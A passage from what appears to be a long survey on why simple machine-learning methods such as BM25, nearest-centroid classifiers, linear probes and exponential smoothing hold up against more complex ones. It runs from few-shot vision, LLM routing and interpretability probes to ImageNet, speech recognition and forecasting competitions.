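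A strong model can also rewrite queries for a dense retriever and read its results carefully, so none of this is specific to BM25. But the choice of retriever matters less with such a model. When Xue and colleagues had an agent look for the files to edit in 96 programming tasks, swapping its search tool changed the share of exactly correct answers by no more than about 0.04. On 30 of those tasks, that share ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across four setups with three different language models.

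BM25 also depends more on training data when a language model chooses the words. The model that added code terms for Xue and colleagues may have been trained on the public projects they searched. Its additions still helped on changes made after its release, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers, but a company's private code could use names that appear in no model's training data. An agent can learn such names during a search if its first few queries return documents that contain them.

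## When a simple classifier reads learned features

BM25 copes with new data partly because it has learned almost nothing. By contrast, a simple classifier on top of a neural network can last because the network has already done the difficult learning, as ResNet-50 had for Alain and Bengio's probes.

If this is right, a simple classifier should become more accurate whenever the network improves, even though nobody changes the classifier. The lead of more elaborate classifiers should also shrink, because fewer mistakes remain for them to correct. (The explanation can't account for the nearest-neighbour recommenders that beat neural networks, since those used raw records of users and items.)

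### How separation limits a cleverer rule

Suppose two classes are equally common and a feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The averages of the two classes are a distance Δ apart. The best rule puts the boundary halfway between them. It makes a mistake when an example falls more than Δ/2 from its own average, towards the other class, so

accuracy = Φ(Δ/2)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

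| Separation Δ | Accuracy of the best linear rule | Most that any other rule could add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 30.9 points |
| 2 | 84.1% | 15.9 points |
| 3 | 93.3% | 6.7 points |
| 4 | 97.7% | 2.3 points |

The same formula works for many features if they vary independently within each class, each with a standard deviation of 1. Δ is then the distance between the two classes' average vectors, or centroids, and the best rule assigns each example to the nearer centroid. This nearest-centroid rule has a flat boundary between any two classes, so with two classes it is a linear classifier whose weights are the difference between the centroids.

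The last column gives an upper limit on how much another rule could improve on the linear one. If the classes follow these bell curves exactly, no rule using the same features can beat the linear one. Real features don't fit the curves as neatly, so a curved boundary may help, but at a separation of 4 it can add at most 2.3 points.

Simple and elaborate methods can also tie at low accuracy when noise in the data prevents any method from doing much better, as may happen in predicting hospital readmissions. They tie at high accuracy when the classes are well separated.

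### Recognising new classes from a few photographs

In few-shot classification, a researcher trains a network on some classes of photographs and then tests it on new classes. A typical task has five classes with one or five labelled examples of each, so guessing is right 20% of the time. Many methods use meta-learning, which trains a network on thousands of these small tasks so that it learns how to learn from a few examples.

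Wang, Chao and colleagues (2019) used no meta-learning in *SimpleShot*. They trained networks in the ordinary way on 64 classes from the miniImageNet collection, then assigned each photograph from 20 new classes to the class with the nearest centroid. Before measuring distances, they subtracted the average feature vector of the original classes and scaled every vector to length 1. The table compares their accuracy over 10,000 tasks with the published results of FEAT, a strong meta-learning method, on two of the same types of network.

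| Network | Examples per class | Nearest centroid | FEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers | 1 | 49.7% | 55.2% |
| Four layers | 5 | 66.9% | 71.6% |
| Wide residual network, 28 layers | 1 | 63.5% | 65.1% |
| Wide residual network, 28 layers | 5 | 80.3% | 81.1% |

With one example per class, the better network raised the accuracy of the simple method by almost 14 points and cut FEAT's lead from 5.5 points to 1.6. With five examples, the lead fell from 4.7 points to 0.8. We would expect this if accuracy depends mostly on the network. The form of the features also matters. Without the subtraction and scaling, accuracy on the four-layer network with one example per class was only 33.2%.

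Differences in published results can come from how researchers trained each method, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran several methods under the same conditions in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*. They too found that deeper networks shrank the performance gaps between methods, as long as the new classes resembled the old ones. When they trained on everyday objects and tested on species of birds, the meta-learning methods did worse than a baseline that kept the network fixed and fitted a new linear classifier.

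Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, retrained the network but kept the same kind of classifier. They fitted logistic regression to the features of an ordinary 12-layer network. Then they trained new copies of the network, each to match both the true labels and the previous copy's predictions, and fitted logistic regression again. MetaOptNet, the meta-learning method in the table, used the same network design.

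| Collection | Examples per class | MetaOptNet | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 1 | 62.6% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| miniImageNet | 5 | 78.6% | 79.6% | 82.1% |
| tieredImageNet | 1 | 66.0% | 69.7% | 71.5% |
| tieredImageNet | 5 | 81.6% | 84.4% | 86.0% |

Plain logistic regression matched MetaOptNet within the margins of error in the first row and beat it in the other three. Retraining the network but keeping the same classifier added another 1.6 to 2.8 points, so the gain can't have come from a better classifier.

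### Features learned without labels

Unlike the few-shot networks, which learned from labels for other classes, self-supervised vision models learn from photographs alone, for example by giving similar outputs to different crops of the same picture. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained such models in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* and used labelled photographs only for the final classifier. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, a nearest-neighbour classifier using a small model's features was right 78.3% of the time, and a linear classifier using a larger model's features reached 80.1%.

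Adjusting every weight in the network to fit the labels is a far more elaborate final step, but in *DINOv2* (2023), a later self-supervised model, it improved on the linear classifier by only a little over two points.

Researchers now use simple classifiers to evaluate new vision models. *DINOv3* (2025) uses linear probes to test how well its model outlines objects and estimates depth, and methods that require no training to test how well it tracks objects through a video. But it classifies whole videos with a small attention-based classifier, which is more complicated than a linear probe.

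*Growing to See* (2026) evaluates learned features with two simple classifiers, a nearest-neighbour vote and a linear classifier. In the vote, each neighbour's weight is proportional to e^(s/0.07), where s is its cosine similarity to the test photograph, so a neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 counts about four times as much as one with 0.8. The researchers try four values of k, the number of neighbours, and seven learning rates for the linear classifier, then report the best accuracy on the validation photographs. This makes the scores optimistic, though probably only slightly with 50,000 photographs.

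Judging networks by this measure may also favour those whose features happen to suit simple classifiers. Some of the success of simple classifiers in vision could therefore come from how researchers select their models. Companies choose language models mainly for other qualities, so linear probes on those models may not benefit in the same way.

### Choosing a language model for each query

A simple method can do well on learned features even when those features haven't made the task easy. A company with access to several language models may use a program called a router to send each query to the cheapest model that can answer it. The router usually bases its choice on an embedding of the query. A nearest-neighbour router finds similar past queries and picks the model that did best on them for the price.

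In *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, Li (2025) compared this method with linear models and several kinds of neural network. The score below measures answer quality across a range of budgets, with a maximum of 100. Random choice scores 40.4, and an oracle that knows in advance how well every model will answer scores 64.9. The third column comes from a separate test in which Li trained the routers on one dataset and used them on others.

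| Router | Average score | Points lost on other datasets | Time to route a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 53.1 | 3.3 | 85 seconds |
| Nearest neighbours (k = 100) | 52.7 | 2.6 | 66 seconds |
| Graph neural network | 51.8 | 3.8 | 872 seconds |
| Small neural network | 51.7 | 4.2 | 116 seconds |
| Attention-based network | 50.2 | 4.5 | 883 seconds |

Li attributes the result to the embeddings, in which nearby queries tend to suit the same models. On two datasets, the distance between two queries correlated with the agreement of the models' scores on them at −0.82 and −0.88. Li grouped the pairs by distance before computing these correlations, which usually makes them stronger than they would be for individual pairs.

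A larger study points to a different explanation. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, tested 21 routers on five benchmarks. A nearest-neighbour router chose a model that answered correctly 76.95% of the time, compared with 77.01% for the best router. Yet the best routers were 10 to 30 points below an oracle that picks a correct model whenever one exists. The routers had mostly learned which models are strongest overall, and they kept choosing those models even on hard queries that only a few other models could answer.

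The gap between a router and the oracle exaggerates how much a better router could gain. Suppose each of two models answers half of all queries correctly, independently of the other and for reasons that don't show in the query. The oracle is then right 75% of the time, but no real router can do better than 50%. To check whether random variation between a model's answers could explain the gap, Lu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each query and took the majority result. About 93% of the gap remained. Such variation therefore explains little of the gap, but this doesn't show that the query contains the information a router would need to close the rest.

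They also tried to improve the features. A larger embedding network alone raised the average accuracy of eight trained routers by 0.13 points. Using that network with over ten times as many training queries and adjusting it to the task raised accuracy by 1.24 points. Nearest neighbours, with the extra data and the larger network but without that adjustment, matched the eight routers' average accuracy of 69.4%. All of this looks more like a noise ceiling than like well-separated classes.

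If so, routers need different inputs. Lu and colleagues suggest giving a router the beginning of a model's answer. *VDAR-Router* (2026) keeps the nearest-neighbour search but embeds an analysis of the query's difficulty instead of the query.

### Why activations might be linearly readable

A linear probe on a language model benefits in the same way as these image classifiers only if the model's activations keep the relevant concept separate. Many interpretability researchers expect this because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores concepts as directions in its activations. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is that the activation vector h is a weighted sum

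h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

where zᵢ is the strength of concept i in the text and aᵢ is its direction. The second, linear accessibility, is that every concept has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ · h is close to zᵢ. Probes depend on the second claim, and it doesn't follow from the first.

Most versions of the hypothesis add that only a few concepts are active in any one text. Without that condition, many sets of directions could describe the same activations equally well. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) shows that if the active concepts occur in enough combinations, any smaller set of directions must use twice as many of its directions to describe some inputs.

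Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that training produces linear accessibility because the transformer architecture of language models requires it. A transformer's last step multiplies the activations by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Attention, which moves information between tokens, also passes that information through a matrix. They argue that a concept the model communicates through such a linear step must have a direction that stays the same in every context.

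Their proof starts with a concept f that occurs in more than one context. It also assumes that some weighted sum of the outputs reveals the concept's value, which means that for some φ and g, and every context c,

φ · W h(c) = g(f(c))

Writing w for Wᵀφ turns this into w · h(c) = g(f(c)). If f has the same value in two contexts, then

w · (h(c₁) − h(c₂)) = 0

so their activations can differ only at right angles to w. Everything that the linear step uses to read the concept therefore lies along one fixed direction.

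The proof is short because the assumption contains most of the conclusion. If g gives different numbers for different values of the concept, then w is already a perfect linear probe. The theorem shows that a linearly readable concept has a fixed direction, but not which concepts are linearly readable. A transformer can also use concepts that aren't, because the small nonlinear networks between its attention steps can detect, for example, that exactly one of two properties is present. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem may not cover concepts the model uses through nonlinear steps.

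A linear probe can fail to read even the answer that a model was trained to give. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to do modular division with 97 possible answers, and replaced its linear output step with a nonlinear network. The model was right about 95% of the time on validation data, but a linear probe on the same activations was right only about 20% of the time. In some training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded. A linear output step is therefore one plausible reason for linear readability, but the experiment didn't test concepts that the model never has to output.

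They also tested whether a word's own activations give the direction for its concept. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, they used the activations for names such as "France" to classify descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The method needed no training, and its accuracy on eight tasks ranged from 52% to 89%, compared with 17% to 25% for guessing. Each figure is for the best of the model's many attention heads, the units that carry out attention, so some of the accuracy may be luck. Still, the results suggest that many everyday concepts have a fairly stable direction.

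### More concepts than dimensions

A language model may need far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Their directions then can't all be at right angles, and a probe for one concept also responds to others:

bᵢ · h = zᵢ (bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

The second term is called interference. Suppose k concepts are active, each with a strength of 1, and all directions are random unit vectors in d dimensions. The dot product of two such vectors typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d. In the worst case, the dot products all have the same sign and add up to about k/√d, so d must grow in proportion to k² to keep interference small. If the signs vary at random, most of the interference cancels and the total is about √(k/d), so d only needs to grow in proportion to k.

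Garg and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a linear method that must read every concept accurately in every combination of k concepts needs a number of dimensions that grows roughly as k², even if each probe has a threshold. A nonlinear method that searches for the smallest set of concepts consistent with the activations needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions, where m is the number of concepts stored.

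*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses these formulas to argue against linear probes. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, the formulas give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear reading and 20,000 for linear reading. A typical language model has 4,096 dimensions, enough for nonlinear reading but not for linear reading. However, the formulas leave out unknown constant factors, so neither number is a real threshold.

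Most inputs are also much easier than the worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proved that linear reading of a typical input needs only about k log m dimensions if the directions are random. With 100 active concepts and 4,096 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of √(100/4096) = 0.16, so a probe's reading is close to 1 when its concept is present and close to 0 when it is absent.

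With a threshold of 0.5, each probe is wrong about 0.07% of the time. That error rate is excellent for one concept on a balanced test, but a million such probes would produce about 700 false alarms alongside the 100 concepts that are present. Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves about one false alarm but misses five or six of the 100 concepts. So linear reading can work well with far fewer than 20,000 dimensions if the directions of the active concepts are unrelated. Real concepts that often occur together may have similar directions, and their interference may not cancel.

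### A probe that fails on a new combination

Barin-Pacela and colleagues are mainly concerned with combinations of concepts that were missing from the probe's training data. A small example with three concepts in two dimensions shows what can go wrong. Each concept is either absent (0) or present (1), and the directions are

a₁ = (0.6, 0.8), a₂ = (1, 0), a₃ = (0, 1)

A researcher wants to detect concept 1. In the training data, every positive example contains concepts 1 and 2, and every negative example contains concepts 2 and 3. A probe with its boundary halfway between the two groups computes 3x − y for an activation (x, y) and classifies concept 1 as present if the result is above 3.

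| Active concepts | Activation | Probe's score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (training) | (1.6, 0.8) | 4 | present, correct |
| 2 and 3 (training) | (1, 1) | 2 | absent, correct |
| 1 and 3 (new) | (0.6, 1.8) | 0 | absent, wrong |

The probe adds 1 to the score for concept 1, adds 3 for concept 2 and subtracts 1 for concept 3. Concept 2 was present in every training example, so training set the threshold with those 3 points included. When concept 2 is missing, the score falls far below the threshold even when concept 1 is present. The probe would still have perfect accuracy on a test with more examples of the two training combinations.

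More varied training data would fix this mistake. A probe trained on all three pairs can learn the rule x + y > 2.2, which classifies every pair correctly. But no linear probe can also handle concepts that occur alone. The four possible activations without concept 1 are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the corners of a square. Concept 1 on its own gives (0.6, 0.8), which lies inside that square. A linear score at a point inside a square can't be higher than the scores at all four corners, so any probe that detects concept 1 on its own must also give a false positive for at least one corner.

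Concept 1 can still be fully recovered from the activations. With at most two of the three concepts active, there are seven possible combinations, and each gives a different point, so someone who knows the three directions can work out which concepts are present. A linear probe cannot recover concept 1, even though the concept is linearly represented.

Having too few dimensions is only part of the problem. Even with three dimensions and all directions at right angles, the same two training combinations would put the new one exactly on the probe's boundary, because the training data doesn't distinguish the presence of concept 1 from the absence of concept 3. But in that case, better data could always produce a probe that works on every combination.

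Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested larger versions of this problem with artificial data. One method searched for a small set of concepts separately for each input. Given the true directions, it was right about 97% of the time on new combinations. When it had to learn the directions from the data, with up to 500 concepts, it was right 92% of the time, and a linear probe was right 83% of the time. With many more concepts, the method failed to learn the directions and was less accurate than the probe.

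Learning the directions now seems to be the main obstacle for sparse autoencoders as well. Barin-Pacela and colleagues originally thought the obstacle was that autoencoders compute concept strengths in a single step instead of searching for them. But in a revised version of the paper, searching with the directions an autoencoder had learned did not help much.

On real activations, the advantage almost disappears. Across eight text classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, the search method with learned directions averaged 95.8% and the linear probe 95.6%. None of these tasks tested new combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does so for natural text. Probes can provably fail on new combinations, but nobody has yet measured how often they do on real language models.

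## When simple methods were overtaken: images, speech and forecasting

Because logistic regression and BM25 are still in use, people ask why they have lasted. Other simple methods also once led their fields, but newer methods beat them so clearly that researchers dropped them within a few years. A good explanation of why some simple methods last should also predict which ones don't.

### Image classification in 2012

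The ImageNet contest, held every year from 2010 to 2017, gave teams about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of a thousand classes. A program could name five classes for each test photograph and was marked wrong only if the right one was not among them.

The ImageNet winners in 2010 and 2011 used linear classifiers on hand-designed features. A typical system computed SIFT descriptors (2004), which summarise how brightness changes around points in the picture. It pooled them into one long vector and passed that to a linear support vector machine, which, like logistic regression, draws flat boundaries between classes. In 2012 a team from Toronto entered a deep network that had 60 million weights and took raw pixels as input. The last two rows of the table come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the rest come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition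 Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

| Year | System | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Winner, hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Winner, hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Runner-up, hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| 2012 | Winner, deep network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Winner, deep networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Winner, deep network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Winner, deep network | 3.6% |
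| 2017 | Winner, deep network | 2.3% |

A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on this task. The organisers replaced some classes between years, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the Toronto team also tested a network on the 2010 photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) reports an error rate of 17.0%, against 28.2% for the 2010 winner.

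Every team had the same training photographs, so more data can't explain the gap between the two 2012 entries. When the Toronto team added extra photographs, its error fell only from 16.4% to 15.3%. But the network probably couldn't have won without a large dataset. An earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, had about 20,000 photographs in 2010, or one for every 3,000 of the network's weights, while ImageNet had one for every 50. Fast graphics processors also made the training practical.

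The 2012 winner differed from its rivals mainly in learning its features instead of using hand-designed ones, which had led for less than a decade. Its last layer was still a linear classifier, and linear classifiers on learned features went on to do very well. By 2013 the vast majority of entries used deep networks. Hand-designed features lasted a year longer in object detection, where the 2013 winner used a network only to rescore its results.

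### Speech recognition in 2011

Gaussian mixture models had a longer reign, having been the standard in speech recognition since the 1980s. A recogniser cuts a recording into short frames and needs to know how likely each possible speech sound, or state s, is to produce a frame x. A Gaussian mixture describes every state as a sum of bell curves:

p(x | s) = c₁N₁(x) + c₂N₂(x) + … + c_M N_M(x)

Each N is a bell curve with its own centre and spread, and the weights c add up to 1. A hidden Markov model uses these probabilities to find the most likely sequence of states, and from that the words.

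A neural network estimates the reverse, the probability of each state given the frame. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

p(x | s) = p(s | x) p(x) / p(s)

Since p(x) is the same for every state, the recogniser can compare states by p(s | x) / p(s). Engineers could therefore replace the mixtures with a network and keep the rest of the system.

Researchers had tried this since the early 1990s without displacing the mixtures. Then, in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), Seide, Li and Yu trained networks with up to nine hidden layers on more than 300 hours of telephone calls. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken, fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. On four tasks that resembled the training data less, the networks made 22 to 28% fewer errors than the mixtures.

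The baseline doesn't look weak. It was trained specifically to tell competing transcriptions apart, and Seide, Li and colleagues (2011) add in *Feature engineering in context-dependent deep neural networks for conversational speech transcription* that it used a feature transform developed for Gaussian mixtures. An earlier network of the same kind, trained on tens of hours of speech, had made only 16% fewer errors than Gaussian mixtures. The later system had both more data and many more states, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of data.

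### The M competitions

Forecasting is a less tidy case. One of its standard simple methods is exponential smoothing, which Robert Brown developed for the US Navy during the Second World War to help track submarines. It keeps a running estimate, the level, and moves it part of the way towards each new value:

new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old level

If α is 0.3, the old level is 100 and the latest value is 120, the new level is 106, which is also the forecast. Other versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern. ARIMA, a more sophisticated family of models, predicts a value from a weighted sum of earlier values and earlier errors.

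Spyros Makridakis began comparing forecasting methods in 1979 and later organised the M competitions. The first competition tested 24 methods on up to 1,001 series, as reported in *The accuracy of extrapolation (time series) methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982). Simple models beat sophisticated ARIMA models in the 1979 study and the first two competitions (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020). Theta, one of the two best methods in the third competition, looked complicated at first. Hyndman and Billah later showed that it amounts to averaging a straight-line trend and a form of exponential smoothing, according to R-bloggers' *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*.

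Averaging forecasts was another simple idea that did well. If the errors of two forecasts each have variance v and their correlation is r, the error of the average has variance v(1 + r)/2. With r = 0.6, that is 20% lower than v.

The fourth competition, M4, used 100,000 series and ended in 2018 with a mixed result. The winner combined exponential smoothing formulas with a neural network, and was close to 10% more accurate than an average of standard methods' forecasts. But *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that all six entries that used only machine learning did worse than that average. Twelve of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations of mostly statistical methods.

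Two years later gradient-boosted trees won M5, which asked for forecasts of Walmart's sales. The winner's error was 22.4% lower than the best exponential smoothing benchmark's, whereas the winners of M3 and M4 had beaten their benchmarks by less than 10%. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes two changes in the data that favoured machine learning. Teams received prices, promotions and special events along with past sales, and the 42,840 series were closely related, so a model could learn from one product how another might sell. The exponential smoothing benchmark used only each product's own past sales.

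Even so, only 415 of the 5,507 teams beat exponential smoothing. The best 50 teams improved on it by an average of 40% for Walmart's total sales, but by only about 3% for individual products, whose daily sales are small and erratic. A manager deciding how much of one product to order would have lost little by using exponential smoothing.

### One linear layer against Transformers

Meanwhile, several papers had introduced versions of the transformer, the architecture behind language models, specialised for forecasting hundreds of steps ahead. They reported large gains over older methods. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* that the older methods in these papers all worked one step at a time, using each forecast as input for the next.

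Small errors compound when a method uses each forecast as the input to the next. Suppose a series shrinks to 0.95 of its value at every step, but the model has learned 0.90. Its forecast is about 5% too low after one step and 73% too low after 24 steps, when the true value is 0.95²⁴ = 0.29 of the original and the forecast is 0.90²⁴ = 0.08.

The Transformers mostly predicted all future steps at once, and Zeng and colleagues suspected that this was the real source of their advantage. To check, they built a very simple model that does the same. It multiplies the last L values of a series by a table of weights, W, to get the next T values:

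x̂ = Wx

With 336 past values and 96 future ones, W has 32,256 weights. The researchers also tried variants that first separate out the trend or subtract the last value. The table gives the mean squared error for forecasts 96 steps ahead.

| Data | Linear model with trend separated | Best Transformer | Repeating the last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.140 | 0.193 | 1.588 |
| Road traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 2.723 |
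| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.081 |

Across nine datasets, the linear models usually had 20 to 50% less error than the best of five Transformers. On one set of temperature readings, their errors were nearly equal, at 0.375 and 0.376. On exchange rates, all the Transformers did worse than a forecast that the rates would stay the same.

In forecasting, as in recommender systems, a fairer test reversed the result. But the linear models were new methods, not old ones that had survived, and their lead didn't last. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) found that linear models struggle when a series has no regular cycle or when several series have different cycles. Transformer designers responded by having their models read short stretches of a series, called patches, instead of single values. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for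 Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes this change first among several.

### Pretrained forecasting models

The current challengers are networks that train on a huge collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training, much as tabular foundation models do with tables. Google's TimesFM-3, released on 31 August 2026, was trained on more than a trillion data points. Jain and Sen (2026) report in *TimesFM-3* that the model ranks first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks.

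One of those benchmarks, *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), also includes statistical methods. It compares models on 100 tasks by how much they reduce error relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season.

| Model | Uses related data such as prices | Error reduction | Seconds per 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | Yes | 35.5% | 0.8 |
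| TiRex (pretrained) | No | 30.0% | 0.2 |
| Average of statistical methods | No | 16.4% | 146.9 |

TiRex's error is 70.0% of the naive error and the statistical average's is 83.6%, so TiRex's error is 16% lower (1 − 70.0/83.6) using the same inputs. Chronos-2's error is 23% lower than the statistical average's, though part of that gain comes from the additional data. Most of these researchers had worked at Amazon, which makes Chronos-2. But a general tabular model from Prior Labs, with no special training on time series, has since ranked sixth of 29 on the same benchmark, which suggests that the advantage of pretraining isn't confined to one company's design.

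In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (2026), Rob Hyndman, a statistician who has worked on forecasting for decades, accepts that time series foundation models make forecasting easier but says that no one has demonstrated a general gain in accuracy. He objects that papers often compare these models with badly tuned statistical methods, and that the test data are seldom new to the models. Of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 such models, only 6% had never appeared in any model's training data.

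Shchur and colleagues replace a model's score on any task whose data its developers report training on. It is safer to test on data that didn't exist when the model was trained. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) did this with 101 American economic series, forecasting January 2025 to June 2026. It also used 1,000 monthly series from M4, which TimesFM-3 may have seen in training. The errors below are relative to the average error of a naive forecast on each series' history.

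| Test | TimesFM-3 | Automatic ARIMA | Average of three classical methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4, last 24 months of history only | 1.046 | 1.175 | 1.096 |
| M4, full history | 0.929 | 0.939 | 0.929 |
| Economic series, 2025 to 2026 | 0.607 | 0.540 | 0.556 |

TimesFM-3 led when the methods saw only two years of history. With the full history, usually more than 20 years, it did about as well as the classical average and worse than the four best M4 entries from 2018. The differences on the economic series are small enough to be due to chance. Pretraining seems to make up for missing history, and adds little when a series already has plenty.

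Ebrahim and colleagues also generated 7,200 artificial series, so that no model could have seen them. Over 12 steps, TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method in any setting, while every classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the best method's in at least one setting. The classical methods did worst when they had only two seasonal cycles to learn from. With four or more cycles of data from a seasonal ARIMA process, automatic ARIMA was 21 to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. In longer forecasts, TimesFM-3 also wrongly predicted a steep decline in a series that had grown and then levelled off.

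Other recent tests favour the pretrained models more clearly. They consistently beat statistical baselines on the ten datasets in *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark that keeps adding new data. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026), the best of the pretrained models had errors of about 4% when forecasting Poland's electricity use over the next 12 hours, compared with 14% for ARIMA. Much of that gap could be due to the baselines, because electricity use has a strong daily cycle and none of the three statistical methods seems to have been set up to follow one. When forecasting the price of an American share fund one day ahead, where there is little to predict, the best pretrained model had an error of 0.80% and a random walk with a slight trend had 0.79%.

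### "The Bitter Lesson"

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have outperformed the alternatives by a large margin. Researchers tend to treat the available computing power as fixed, which makes building in their own knowledge of the problem the easiest way to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years. Methods that can use the extra computation to become more accurate, chiefly through search and learning, then overtake those that depend on built-in knowledge.

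Image classification fits this account well. People had designed SIFT using their understanding of pictures, and a network that learned its own features from pixels outperformed it once there was enough data and processing power. Speech recognition fits less well, because Gaussian mixtures also learn from data. The network that outperformed them made weaker assumptions about the shape of the data and needed more computation, but it was one component of a system that still contained a good deal of human design.

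In forecasting, Sutton's lesson would have been a poor guide for several years. M4's winner was built around hand-written formulas, and in 2022 methods that used far more computation lost to a model with one layer of weights. Pretrained Transformers have done better since, as Sutton's supporters can point out. But his essay gives only a loose timescale, a little longer than a typical research project, so a supporter can explain almost any defeat as temporary. More computation also can't help once a method has reached the noise ceiling, as the share prices suggest.

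Sutton argues against built-in knowledge, and a simple method such as nearest neighbours may contain very little of it, so it would be a mistake to read his lesson as a prediction that simple methods will lose.

### Warning signs

A newer method often starts out behind because it needs more data. Suppose the error of a simple method and its rival, in per cent, depends on the number of training examples m, in thousands:

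simple method: 20 + 40/√m

rival: 10 + 80/√m

| Training examples | Simple method | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| 9,000 | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| 16,000 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 64,000 | 25.0% | 20.0% |

A researcher with 9,000 examples would still choose the simple method. But testing both methods on increasing amounts of data would show the gap between them closing, a sign that their ranking may change. Such tests also help to identify a noise ceiling. Extrapolating from them is more reliable for the near future than for the distant one, because real curves are less regular and a falling curve may flatten out.

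The historical cases suggest other signs, though not all of them were visible in time.

| Sign | Case | Visible beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| People designed the features, and there is now enough raw data to learn them | Images | Yes, from 2010 |
| The simple method is far below human accuracy | Images | Yes |
| The simple method has stopped improving | Images: 25.8% error in 2011, 26.2% in 2012 | No, the stall appeared in the same contest as the network |
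| The rival already has a modest lead on a smaller problem | Speech: 16% fewer errors, later 33% | The first lead was, its growth was not |
| The rival can use information that the simple method ignores | M5: prices, promotions and related products | Yes, from the contest's announcement |
| A hybrid with a learned part wins | M4, two years before M5 | Yes, but the pure machine learning entries did badly |
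| Many papers report that the rival is ahead | Forecasting Transformers before 2022 | Yes, and it was misleading |

People are most likely to notice the misleading sign, which often results from unfair comparisons. A rival's past failures can also mislead. In speech recognition, neural networks had failed to displace Gaussian mixtures for two decades before overtaking them in 2011.

These signs come from a handful of cases whose outcomes we already know, so we can't tell how often they would give false alarms. Logistic regression on hospital records also depends on features that people chose, yet it has lasted, probably because many of those datasets are small or wouldn't let a more complex model predict much better. Hand-designed features seem to be a serious weakness only when accuracy is well below the noise ceiling and there is enough data to learn better ones.

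Pretraining changes the second condition, because the data can now come from other series or tables. A small dataset used to be a good reason to expect a simple method to last, but that reason is getting weaker.

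## Linear probes compared with newer interpretability methods

Pretraining has helped newer methods overtake simple ones on tabular data, and it might do the same in interpretability. A linear probe learns only from its labelled examples, often a thousand or fewer, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from hundreds of millions of activations before anyone chooses what to detect. If the directions in that dictionary match the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on a few of them should need fewer labelled examples and work better on unfamiliar text.

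Researchers have mostly tested this idea on tasks where somebody has already named a concept and labelled examples of it. These tasks suit probes, which need both. The results are good evidence about which method to use when people know what they are looking for, but much weaker evidence about how to find concepts that nobody has thought of, which is one of the main reasons for building SAEs.

### SAE probes as an extra option

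Kantamneni and colleagues built their SAE probes in two steps. They ran each training prompt's last-token activations through the SAE to get the strength zᵢ of every direction in the dictionary, and then computed

|average zᵢ over positive examples − average zᵢ over negative examples|

Each SAE probe was a logistic regression fitted only to the strengths of the 16 or 128 directions with the largest differences. Two direction counts and three dictionary sizes made six SAE probes. The five baselines, which used the raw activations, were logistic regression, logistic regression on the directions along which the activations vary most, nearest neighbours, XGBoost and a small neural network.

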